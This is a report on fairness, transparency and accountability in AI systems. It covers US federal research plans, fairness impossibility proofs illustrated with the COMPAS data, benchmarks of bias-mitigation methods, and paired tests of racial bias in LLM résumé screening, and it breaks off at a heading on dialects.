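# Designing Fairness, Transparency and Accountability into AI Systems

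## What the 2016 plan asked for, and who took up the question

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or release before trial. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases that went with a given outcome and applies them to new people. Because records of past cases reflect how people were treated, a model can reproduce a difference between groups that nobody chose to put there. The person affected may have no way to learn why the decision was made or whom to complain to. Research on fairness, transparency and accountability in AI addresses these problems. Some of it measures systems already in use, and the rest tries to engineer the three properties into a system "by design", before anyone relies on it.

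In 2016 the US government asked researchers how to design fairness, transparency and accountability into AI systems. That June, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House, directed another subcommittee, on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), to write a plan for federal AI research. NITRD published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October. The plan's Strategy 3 covers the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, and includes six sentences under the heading "Improving fairness, transparency, and accountability-by-design".

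### Four questions in six sentences

In the 2016 plan, NITRD raised concerns about error and misuse in data-heavy algorithms, and about the "possible ramifications for gender, age, racial, or economic classes". It drew four research questions from these concerns.

How should people collect and use data for AI systems? The passage names this as an important challenge and moves on.

In its 2016 plan, NITRD asked how designers could make AI systems' decisions easy for humans to interpret, so that people could examine them for bias. Transparency here is built in so that somebody can check the system later, which makes design and checking less opposed than the phrase "by design" suggests. Elsewhere in the plan, NITRD acknowledged that decision trees, models that sort cases through a chain of simple questions, can be understood without a separate explanation but "are generally less accurate".

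The 2016 plan raises the question of how to represent and "encode" values and beliefs in a machine. A page later, it outlines some possible approaches, including one in which a program acts and a separate monitor assesses whether each action is legal and ethical. NITRD also admitted that ethical principles are usually worded vaguely, which makes them hard for engineers to turn into precise algorithms.

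Another of the four questions is how far designers can build justice and fairness into a system with current engineering techniques. It is the most careful of the four because it allows the answer "only partly". It fits oddly with an earlier sentence about AI that is "inherently just, fair, transparent, and accountable", which is a much higher standard. Ten years of research could answer the question well without meeting that standard.

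NITRD did not define fairness, transparency or accountability, and it set no measure of success. Accountability gets the least attention. It appears in the heading and in one list of adjectives, but none of the questions is about it. The closest the plan comes to definitions is in Strategy 4, on safety, which describes a transparent system as one that works in a way visible to the user and an auditable system as one that somebody can evaluate. A system could meet both descriptions without anyone being accountable for what it does.

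### The three nouns

In this report, a system is *fair* on a stated measure when it treats groups alike by that measure. The measure has to be stated because there are many measures and their results conflict. A system is *transparent* to the extent that people outside it can find out what it does, what data it uses and why it reached a particular decision. There is *accountability* for a system when an identifiable person or organization has to answer for its decisions, which includes explaining them, correcting the wrong ones and bearing the consequences.

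Fairness, transparency and accountability do not guarantee one another. A lender that publishes its scoring formula, including a deduction for foreign-sounding surnames, is transparent but unfair. A benefits agency might buy a model whose error rates are the same for men and women. If the model wrongly denies a claim, the agency may blame the vendor, the vendor may point to its contract, and nobody may fix the case. The model is then fair by that measure, but no one is accountable for it. Fairness and transparency are at least partly properties of the software, while accountability is a relation between people. Engineers can only support it, for instance by keeping logs that show which version of a model produced which decision.

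### How bias gets in

Suppose a county court trains a model on 10,000 old cases to estimate which defendants will commit a new offense if released before trial. Villagers make up a third of the county's defendants but only a tenth of those cases, because the village courts kept paper records. City defendants who miss a court date tend to offend later, while villagers mostly miss dates because they have no bus. If the court fits one model to all the cases, the city pattern will dominate, and villagers who missed a date will get scores that are too high. This bias comes from unrepresentative data, and digitizing the paper records would help.

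It would not help with choosing which outcome to predict. The court wants to predict offenses, but its files record arrests. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people released in each of two city districts offend again. Police patrol the first district more heavily and make an arrest in two thirds of those cases there, compared with one third in the second. The files would show 20 rearrests per 100 people in the first district and 10 in the second. A model that predicts arrests very well would rate people in the first district as twice the risk, though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

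Some features, usually called proxies, stand in for group membership. The court might delete the race column but keep the postal code. If nine in ten residents of the first district belong to one racial group, the postal code still carries most of the deleted information. If the court deletes the postal code too, some combination of employer, school and age at first arrest may act as a proxy instead. Some of these features also predict the outcome for good reasons, so removing them can reduce accuracy.

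### Counting the mistakes

To compare a tool's mistakes between groups, researchers start with a table that counts each combination of prediction and outcome. In a hypothetical example, the county's tool scores 1,000 defendants, judges release all of them, and police rearrest 300 within two years.

| | Rearrest within two years | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as high risk | 200 | 120 | 320 |
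| Tool does not flag | 100 | 580 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome the tool predicts, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags, here 120 of 700, or about 17%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag, here 100 of 300, or 33%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here the 200 of 320 who were rearrested, or 62.5%.

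The same 120 people worsen both the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, but the two rates have different denominators and matter to different people. A defendant who will stay out of trouble cares about the false positive rate, which is how often the tool flags people like him, while a judge reviewing a flagged file cares about the positive predictive value, which is how often flags turn out to be right. Fairness measures compare such rates across groups, and when base rates differ, there are proven limits on how many of them can match at once. The arrest problem also remains, because if police arrest people unequally, the columns of the table are wrong before the tool makes any predictions.

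American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, and no table of this kind can settle which has occurred. Intentional discrimination means treating people worse because of the group they belong to, as when an official puts race into a formula to disfavor one race. Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face falls more heavily on one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The court's tool, with the race column removed but the postal code kept, could have a disparate impact that nobody intended. Unequal effects alone do not decide such a case. An employer, for example, can defend a hiring test by showing that it measures ability to do the job. Much of the discrimination that designers of learned models worry about is unintended, so the federal retreat since 2025 from enforcing disparate-impact doctrine directly affects them.

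### The request after 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) reprinted the passage word for word. Nearly 50 organizations and individuals had commented on the 2016 plan, and none had asked the government to drop a strategy. The Council called the earlier plan "prescient" for identifying the theme. This is evidence of agreement about the four questions, which the Council left as they stood. In the chapter on safety, it did caution that the words "by design" might wrongly suggest that only designers need worry, when safety needs attention throughout a system's life. The same applies to fairness, since the county's model could start out well calibrated and drift as the police change their patrols.

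Some federal money had followed by then. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had started a program named Explainable AI, which sought learning techniques that people could understand and that still predicted accurately. The program addressed the trade-off between these two goals that NITRD had conceded in 2016. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, had joined with Amazon to fund research on fairness in AI. The topics included explainability, mitigation strategies, ways to validate fairness and, at last, accountability. Amazon's role might raise concerns about a conflict of interest, since the company is a large builder of AI systems. The Council's summary describes the aims of the two programs but gives neither their budgets nor their results.

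Outside government, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023) complained in *Artificial intelligence research strategy of the United States* that the three challenges in Strategy 3 (fairness, transparency and accountability by design; ethical AI; architectures for ethical AI) largely overlap, and that explainability was under a different strategy. They wanted all of Strategy 3 rewritten around accountability, with fairness and explainability as parts of it. Their complaint seems reasonable, since the original passage contains little on accountability.

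They were writing about the 2019 text. By the time their paper came out, the government had replaced it with the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), which no longer has the old heading. Demand for such work had, if anything, grown. Introducing the update, the Executive Office of the President noted that most of the 60-odd public comments concerned either Strategy 3 or safety. The Council kept the idea of design, describing its use to protect security, accessibility, privacy and accountability as an active field that "moves beyond the retroactive analysis of impacts". That list omits fairness, which appears a little later among the things for which researchers should develop metrics. The update also lists "harmful bias mitigation" and "accountable design" as technical work still to do.

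In 2023 the Council also acknowledged, as the 2016 passage had not, that well-known mathematical definitions of bias "make inherently conflicting recommendations", and it asked for ways to resolve the conflicts inside real institutions. The Council now treated fairness as several properties, with a choice among them that engineering cannot make, whereas NITRD had written as if it were one property that engineers might or might not manage to build in. The Council also pointed to communities missing from training data and from development teams, which was the villagers' problem in the example above.

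In 2025 the new administration set out to rewrite the plan. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects 333 responses to a call that ran from April 29 to May 29. The stated aims for the next plan were faster innovation, economic and national security, "human flourishing" and continued American dominance in AI, and they did not include fairness.

Two months later the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised the new research plan, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and named interpretability, control and robustness as its priorities. The 2016 plan had called for interpretability to help people find bias in a system, whereas the Action Plan argued that unpredictable systems cannot be used safely in defense or elsewhere that lives are at stake. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology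 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The word "bias" still appears in a rule that agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", but there it refers to political slant in what a model writes, not to unequal error rates.

The promised plan does not seem to have come out. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on August 20, 2026, that OSTP had still not released it. As of December 4, the White House page of OSTP news did not list it among items running up to October 29. The official site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* presents the 2025 Action Plan as the administration's strategy. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of that plan's recommendations and could not publicly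 verify any progress on 33, but its published summary does not mention the research plan. Absence from a list is weaker evidence than an official statement, but a plan that drew 333 comments is unlikely to have been released quietly, so the 2023 update is probably the latest federal research plan on the subject.

### The researchers

Academics had taken up the question before the 2016 plan. A series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began in 2014 and grew into an annual conference, now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It draws lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The program chairs of FAccT (2026) counted 985 submissions for the ninth meeting, in Montréal, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325.

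| Primary focus at FAccT 2026 | Papers | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

For every paper mainly about building and deploying systems, there were between three and four mainly about evaluating them. These counts are too weak to show that the field has given up on design in favor of measurement. A paper that tests whether a new training method reduces bias might well count as evaluation, and a paper under "development and deployment" might describe a hospital's experience with a product it bought. FAccT did not break the submissions down by area, so the imbalance could come from what people wrote or from what reviewers liked. The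 figures also cover only one year, so they can't show a trend. Most important, FAccT is only one outlet. Computer scientists with a new method for training a fairer model often send it to the general machine-learning conferences, and companies that change their own systems need not publish anything.

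## What mathematical proofs rule out

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Courts across the United States use COMPAS in decisions about release, sentencing and parole. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, work, housing and drug use but does not ask about race. ProPublica compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have been labeled low-risk. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label was correct about as often for both groups.

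Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. Whether "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above some higher cutoff, the label was about equally reliable for the two groups (predictive parity). The error rates differed at every cutoff, including the 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. In these data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when reoffending rates are this far apart, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

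### Four criteria and one identity

The dispute is about which numbers should match across groups. *Calibration within groups* means that, in every group, 60% of the people who score 60% have the outcome. COMPAS scores are not percentages, so analysts check a weaker version, that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. COMPAS passes this weaker test. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended. *Predictive parity* means the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in every group. *Error-rate balance* means the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) are each the same in every group. *Demographic parity* means the tool flags the same share of every group, whatever its members go on to do.

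Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity that takes three steps to derive. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the pN people who will reoffend, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

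FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A designer can change every term except the base rate, p. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

The table applies the identity to two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people with the Broward base rates.

| | 51% group | 39% group, same PPV | 39% group, same error rates |
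|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 | 390 |
| Correct flags | 306 | 234 | 234 |
| Wrong flags | 204 | 156 | 254 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 41.6% | 25.6% | 41.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle column, the tool has predictive parity, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged if they are in the 51% group than if they are in the 39% group. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, they serve almost two months more on average. In the right-hand column, that gap is removed by flagging another 98 people in the 39% group who will not reoffend. A flag in that group is now wrong more often than right, and nobody in the 51% group is better off. A designer could instead reduce the wrong flags in the 51% group without missing more reoffenders, but that requires a more accurate tool. Its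 PPV in that group would rise above 60%.

### The proof for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability, before anyone sets a cutoff. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people without the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people with it. The last two conditions extend error-rate balance from yes-or-no flags to scores. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

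The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. In a group with base rate p, the average over everybody is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration forces this average to equal p: if six in ten of the people who score 60% reoffend, and likewise for every other score, then the scores in the group add up to the number of people who reoffend. So (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

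y = 1 − ((1 − p)/p)x

This is a straight line through the point (0, 1), and its slope depends on the base rate. If people who do not reoffend average a score of 0.30, people who do must average about 0.71 in the 51% group and about 0.53 in the 39% group. Balance requires both groups to have the same pair of averages, so that pair must lie on both lines. Lines with different slopes meet only at (0, 1), where everyone who does not reoffend scores 0 and everyone who does scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and even a useless score that gives everyone the group average meets all three conditions. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

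Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, which matters because courts don't need exact equality. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. A 12-point difference in base rates leaves room for compromise. In the table, the tool could wrongly flag 200 people in the 39% group, between the 156 in one solution and the 254 in the other. The false positive rates would then differ by about 9 points and the predictive values by about 6. People will disagree about whether gaps of that size are acceptable.

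### Testing the premises

The base rates of 51% and 39% are rates of rearrest, so the gap between them may partly reflect where the police patrol, as in the earlier example of two city districts. This is a good objection, but the proof still holds because Kleinberg and colleagues assumed nothing about where the outcome data come from. The criteria therefore conflict for any tool judged by those data. If true rates of offending are equal, some tool might meet all the criteria when judged by actual offenses, but nobody could confirm this from arrest records.

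Taking police officers out of the process would not necessarily remove racial disparities from the records. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) discusses Chicago's traffic cameras. There is little reason to think the cameras distinguish drivers by race, yet in 2020 households in majority-Black ZIP codes received tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. Patty and Penn suggest that speed limits and driving conditions vary across the city in ways that correlate with race.

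One reason to prefer demographic parity is distrust of outcome data, which it doesn't require. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, point out that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity, but show that it conflicts with error-rate balance unless base rates match or the classifier is random. They give the example of a hypothetical bank where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay a mortgage on time. The bank can meet both criteria by preselecting 30% of the applicants in each group at random, regardless of who would repay.

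Philosophers have questioned whether fairness requires these criteria. If it does not require some of them, failing to meet them all need not be unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagined people who are each given a coin at random, labeled with its chance of landing heads. They are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms, and an algorithm predicts heads for each coin whose label is above 50%. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Ten of the twenty coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the predictive values are 75% and 60%. Despite these differences, nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Hedden concluded that of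 eleven criteria in the literature, only calibration could be a necessary condition of fairness.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) replied that a risk score describes a defendant by what other, similar people did, whereas the label on a coin describes only that coin. They hold that people have some claim to be treated as individuals, so scores built from other people's records may have to meet extra conditions, such as equal error rates. This limits what Hedden's coin example proves but does not fully answer him, because he also made the argument with ordinary predictions of recidivism. If the people scored by any calibrated tool are sorted into two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms without any unfairness based on room. Hedden grants that race, unlike room membership, is a basis of historical oppression and affects which features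 people have.

Calibration alone does not guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues described a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the same information about white defendants and scores them all at 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies the same cutoff to everyone, yet he detains only Black people.

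Calibration may not always be necessary for fairness either. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, used a philosophical definition under which wrongful discrimination leaves members of a group worse off. They gave one example, a recommendation system, in which uncalibrated scores do that, and another in which a decision maker uses uncalibrated scores with equal error rates and no group is left worse off. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed a weaker substitute called Spanning, which follows from calibration but can be combined with error-rate balance in nontrivial cases.

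A tool like COMPAS produces both a score and a label, which can meet different criteria. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) proved that decisions with equal error rates can come from a calibrated score, provided that in each group the people flagged reoffend at a rate no lower than the cutoff and the people not flagged reoffend at a rate below it. The left and right columns of the table give an example. If each person's score is the reoffending rate of the people who share their group and label, flagged and unflagged people score 60% and 42% in the 51% group, and 48% and 30% in the 39% group. These scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 45% reproduces the flags with their equal error rates. A cutoff of 50% would not, because it flags no one in the 39% group.

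Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version of this method to the Broward scores, with a cutoff of 54%. It removed the racial differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated, although the impossibility results are usually read as showing that COMPAS could not have both. But predictive parity still fails, as Chouldechova's identity requires, and the error rates could become unequal again if a judge used a different cutoff.

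These proofs treat behavior as fixed, but people may act differently if they know how a tool will classify them. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) modeled people who comply with a rule when the expected gain exceeds the burden of complying. The gain is the benefit of a favorable decision (the stakes) multiplied by how much complying raises the chance of receiving one. In this model, an agency can randomize some decisions until error rates match across groups, then adjust the stakes for each group until the groups comply at the same rate. Base rates are then equal, so predictive parity and error-rate balance both hold.

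However, the same decision may have to carry different consequences for different groups. Suppose that compliance costs one unit more on average in one group, with the same spread, and that compliers in both groups are 50 percentage points more likely than non-compliers to get a favorable decision. The stakes for the group with higher costs must then be two units larger. Equal stakes can work when neither group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. Penn and Patty change behavior to reach the theorem's exception for equal base rates, and they say plainly that this does not refute the theorem. Their model suits tax compliance better than criminal records or medical diagnoses, which incentives cannot change after the fact.

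### What fairness constraints would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the trade-offs of imposing such criteria on pretrial release decisions. They trained a risk model on 3,377 Broward defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is a single risk cutoff for everybody. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule sets a different cutoff for each race, so it releases some people above the single cutoff and detains lower-risk people in their place.

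| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the unconstrained rule would have released the person. The figures are estimates from past records, not results from a court that tried the rules. The increases are relative to the safest rule the model could find, so a constrained rule might still do better than current judges. The estimates are also affected by unequal policing, since they count arrests as crimes. And they hold detention at 30%, though a county could spend money on services that keep released people out of trouble, an option Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention.

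### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

The proofs above show that some combinations of fairness criteria cannot all be met at once, so a county cannot avoid argument by testing its tool against every proposed criterion and fixing whatever fails. Smola and Smola (2026) proved separately, in *The Pokémon Theorem*, that passing every test on a finite checklist does not certify that a tool is fair.

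Their setting has two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. A typical criterion compares the groups' averages of some quantity computed from people's data, such as whether the tool flags them. The main assumption is that the two groups' data have different distributions. The whole difference between the distributions can be pictured as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A tool passes a criterion when the direction is at right angles to the arrow. Even if the tool passes every criterion on a list, the arrow still has some length, so the tool fails the criterion that points along it. Adding that criterion to the list doesn't solve the problem, because for any finite list there are groups that pass it and still differ. Equal base rates help with the 2016 theorems but not with this result.

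How worrying this is depends on whether every difference between groups counts as unfairness. In Hedden's example, some criterion must fail because the rooms contain different coins, but nobody is treated unfairly. The theorem also doesn't rule out limited certificates. If a regulator cares only about the averages of ten listed features and their weighted sums, ten tests are enough.

Smola and Smola also worked out how closely a tool can approximate fairness. The difference that remains after the best possible tests shrinks as the number of tests grows, and in the COMPAS data it became too small to measure after two tests. For yes-or-no decisions, they proved a bound on demographic parity and error-rate balance together. The gap between groups in the share flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the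 amount by which the tool's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate.

In the right-hand column of the table, the error rates match exactly, and the tool's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 18.4 points. Twelve percent of that is 2.2 points, which is the gap between the shares of people flagged in the two groups, 51.0% and 48.8%. A tool this weak comes close to meeting both criteria. A better tool, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, would flag the two groups at rates 9.6 points apart. The same bound applies if engineers try to remove group information from the data before training a model. When base rates differ, data that satisfy both criteria exactly are useless for predicting the outcome.

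*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that disparities can also arise from the prediction task. If the lowest achievable error rate is 20% for one group and 5% for another, equal error rates must be at least 20%, so the only way to reach equality is to predict worse for the easier group. Than also derived limits from small samples and from models too simple to capture one group's pattern. The small-sample result does not rule out equal costs for the two groups, because it shows only that the expected ratio between their costs is at least 1/4 in the worst case, and equal costs give a ratio of 1.

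### Choosing a criterion

None of these proofs settles which fairness criterion to keep when the criteria conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one, and the choice depends on what a flag does to a person. If a flag leads to detention, the worst mistake for the defendant is a false positive, which is a reason to care about equal error rates. Chouldechova notes that federal courts have a risk score meant to direct help to people under supervision. A false negative there may leave someone without support they needed. Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter more in hiring. Hedden advises looking beyond the algorithm as well, since a county can keep a calibrated score and change what happens to the people who score high.

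## What controlled experiments show about removing bias and explaining decisions

Once a county or a bank has chosen a fairness criterion, its engineers can use mitigation methods in three places to make a model meet it. They can change the training data, for instance by giving more weight to the villagers whom the old records left out. They can change the training objective so that it penalizes unequal treatment of groups as well as wrong predictions. Or they can leave the finished model alone and change what happens to its outputs. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies from software engineering and found that most concentrated on outputs and that few of the methods were close to industrial use.

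### Adjusting the outputs

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to balance an existing score's error rates across groups without retraining the model. Suppose the county's tool sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk. It was trained mostly on city cases, so it identifies reoffenders better in the city than in the villages. For each cutoff, an engineer calculates each group's false positive rate and the share of its reoffenders whom the tool catches, which is 100% minus the false negative rate.

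| Rule | City: wrongly flagged | City: reoffenders caught | Villages: wrongly flagged | Villages: reoffenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high scores only | 20% | 80% | 10% | 35% |
| Flag medium and high scores | 50% | 95% | 30% | 65% |
| Adjusted rule | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The engineer plots each pair of numbers as a point on a graph. Flagging nobody gives the point (0, 0), and flagging everybody gives (100, 100). Straight lines between a group's points enclose all the useful combinations of error rates the county can reach for that group. The county reaches the points between two cutoffs by randomizing. If it flags every high-scoring villager and tosses a coin to decide whether to flag each medium-scoring one, its rates are 20% and 50%, halfway between the first two rows.

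Error-rate balance requires both groups to be at the same point. The villages' area lies entirely inside the city's, so the villages' area sets the limit. If the county will accept a false positive rate of 20%, it can catch at most 50% of reoffenders in each group. It applies the coin-toss rule to villagers. It could do better than that for city defendants, so it has to make its decisions about them worse by ignoring the score for a random half of them and flagging one in five of that half by lottery.

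The county now misses 50 of every 100 city reoffenders, up from 20 when it flagged only high scores, and it wrongly flags just as many city people. It catches more reoffenders in the villages but wrongly flags twice as many villagers. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in letting the worst-served group set the limit, because a decision maker who wants better results has to predict better for that group. This works if the mistakes hurt the decision maker. A bank that turns away good borrowers loses money, but when a county misses reoffenders, much of the harm falls on their victims.

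A milder version, equal opportunity, equalizes only one of the error rates. A lender might require that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The lender then needs only two fixed cutoffs and no lottery.

Both versions require past outcomes for each group when the engineer sets the cutoffs, and each person's group when the decision is made. A lender that does not record race cannot use them to equalize treatment by race. If it does record race, two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because of their race, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on intentional discrimination.

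Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a model's outputs can meet the fairness criterion with as little loss of accuracy as any change to the data or training, provided the original score is the best possible prediction from the available data. Real scores fall short of that, so only experiments can show which methods work best in practice.

### Seven methods on 136 problems

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven bias mitigation methods on FairGround, their collection of 44 datasets from fields such as law, finance and education. Two of the methods change the data, four change the training, and one is the output adjustment described above. Combining each dataset with different sensitive attributes, such as age or sex, gave them 136 test problems. They ran each method and an unmodified model five times on every problem, with different splits of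 the data, which made 5,440 models. They measured each model's accuracy in two ways and its fairness by the gaps between groups in error rates and selection rates.

No method was consistently best. Three tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between problems. One of the three recodes the data to hide group membership, and it sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains the model against a second one that predicts people's group from the first model's predictions. It often improved fairness but greatly reduced accuracy, so its rank depends on which measure the user cares about. In many cases, a method changed a measure by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, which hardly justifies using it.

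Simson and colleagues also looked for properties of a dataset that predict whether a method will work. The most important property overall was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute, or how many proxies the data contain. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A bank therefore learns little from a paper that reports success on one popular dataset, and would do better to try several methods on its own records.

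The benchmark also has limits. Nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States, and the researchers reduced every sensitive attribute to a majority and a minority so that it would suit all seven methods. They present the rankings as an illustration, so it would be a mistake to use them to choose a method. It is more useful to know that the rankings are unstable.

### Paired tests of résumé screening

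A language model that screens résumés may answer in words instead of giving a score, so engineers have no cutoff to adjust. Researchers usually can't calculate its error rates either, because they have no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. They instead use paired tests, giving the model two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real American job postings, with four pairs per posting. The two candidates differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to giving each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named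 candidate in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that economists had measured among human recruiters at 108 large companies.

Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected in later rounds of training meant to make models behave well. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training and included only one model released before 2024.

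Racial and gender gaps can be much larger when the prompt resembles one used in real hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 information technology résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, this instruction kept the gaps close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. In three commercial models, asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer could easily test a model with a plain prompt, find no bias and then deploy it with a prompt that produces bias.

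Older work at the University of Washington found the opposite. Three language models that ranked résumés favored white-associated names 85% of the time. The difference in tasks partly explains the disagreement. A ranking has to put one of two nearly equal résumés first, however small the difference, while a yes-or-no answer changes only if the difference is big enough. In Gao and colleagues' test, changing the name changed the answer in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. The 85% also measures how often the models preferred white-associated names, whereas the 2.12 points measure how much the preference changed candidates' chances. The choice of models matters too, since Gao and colleagues found opposite gaps in models released a year apart.

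Karvonen and Marks also tested a way to reduce bias by changing a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it reads a text. They averaged the activations over texts about Black candidates and over texts about White candidates, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that tracks race. When the model reads a new résumé, their program shifts the activations along that direction to the midpoint between the averages. It does the same for gender.

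In four models with publicly available weights, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This is the most encouraging mitigation result here, though it comes from résumés in one industry and covers only two racial groups. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which employers renting a commercial model usually lack. Treating paired résumés identically does not guarantee equal selection rates, because a model that ignores race will still select fewer members of a group that has had less access to the experience a job requires.

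### Dialects and accents

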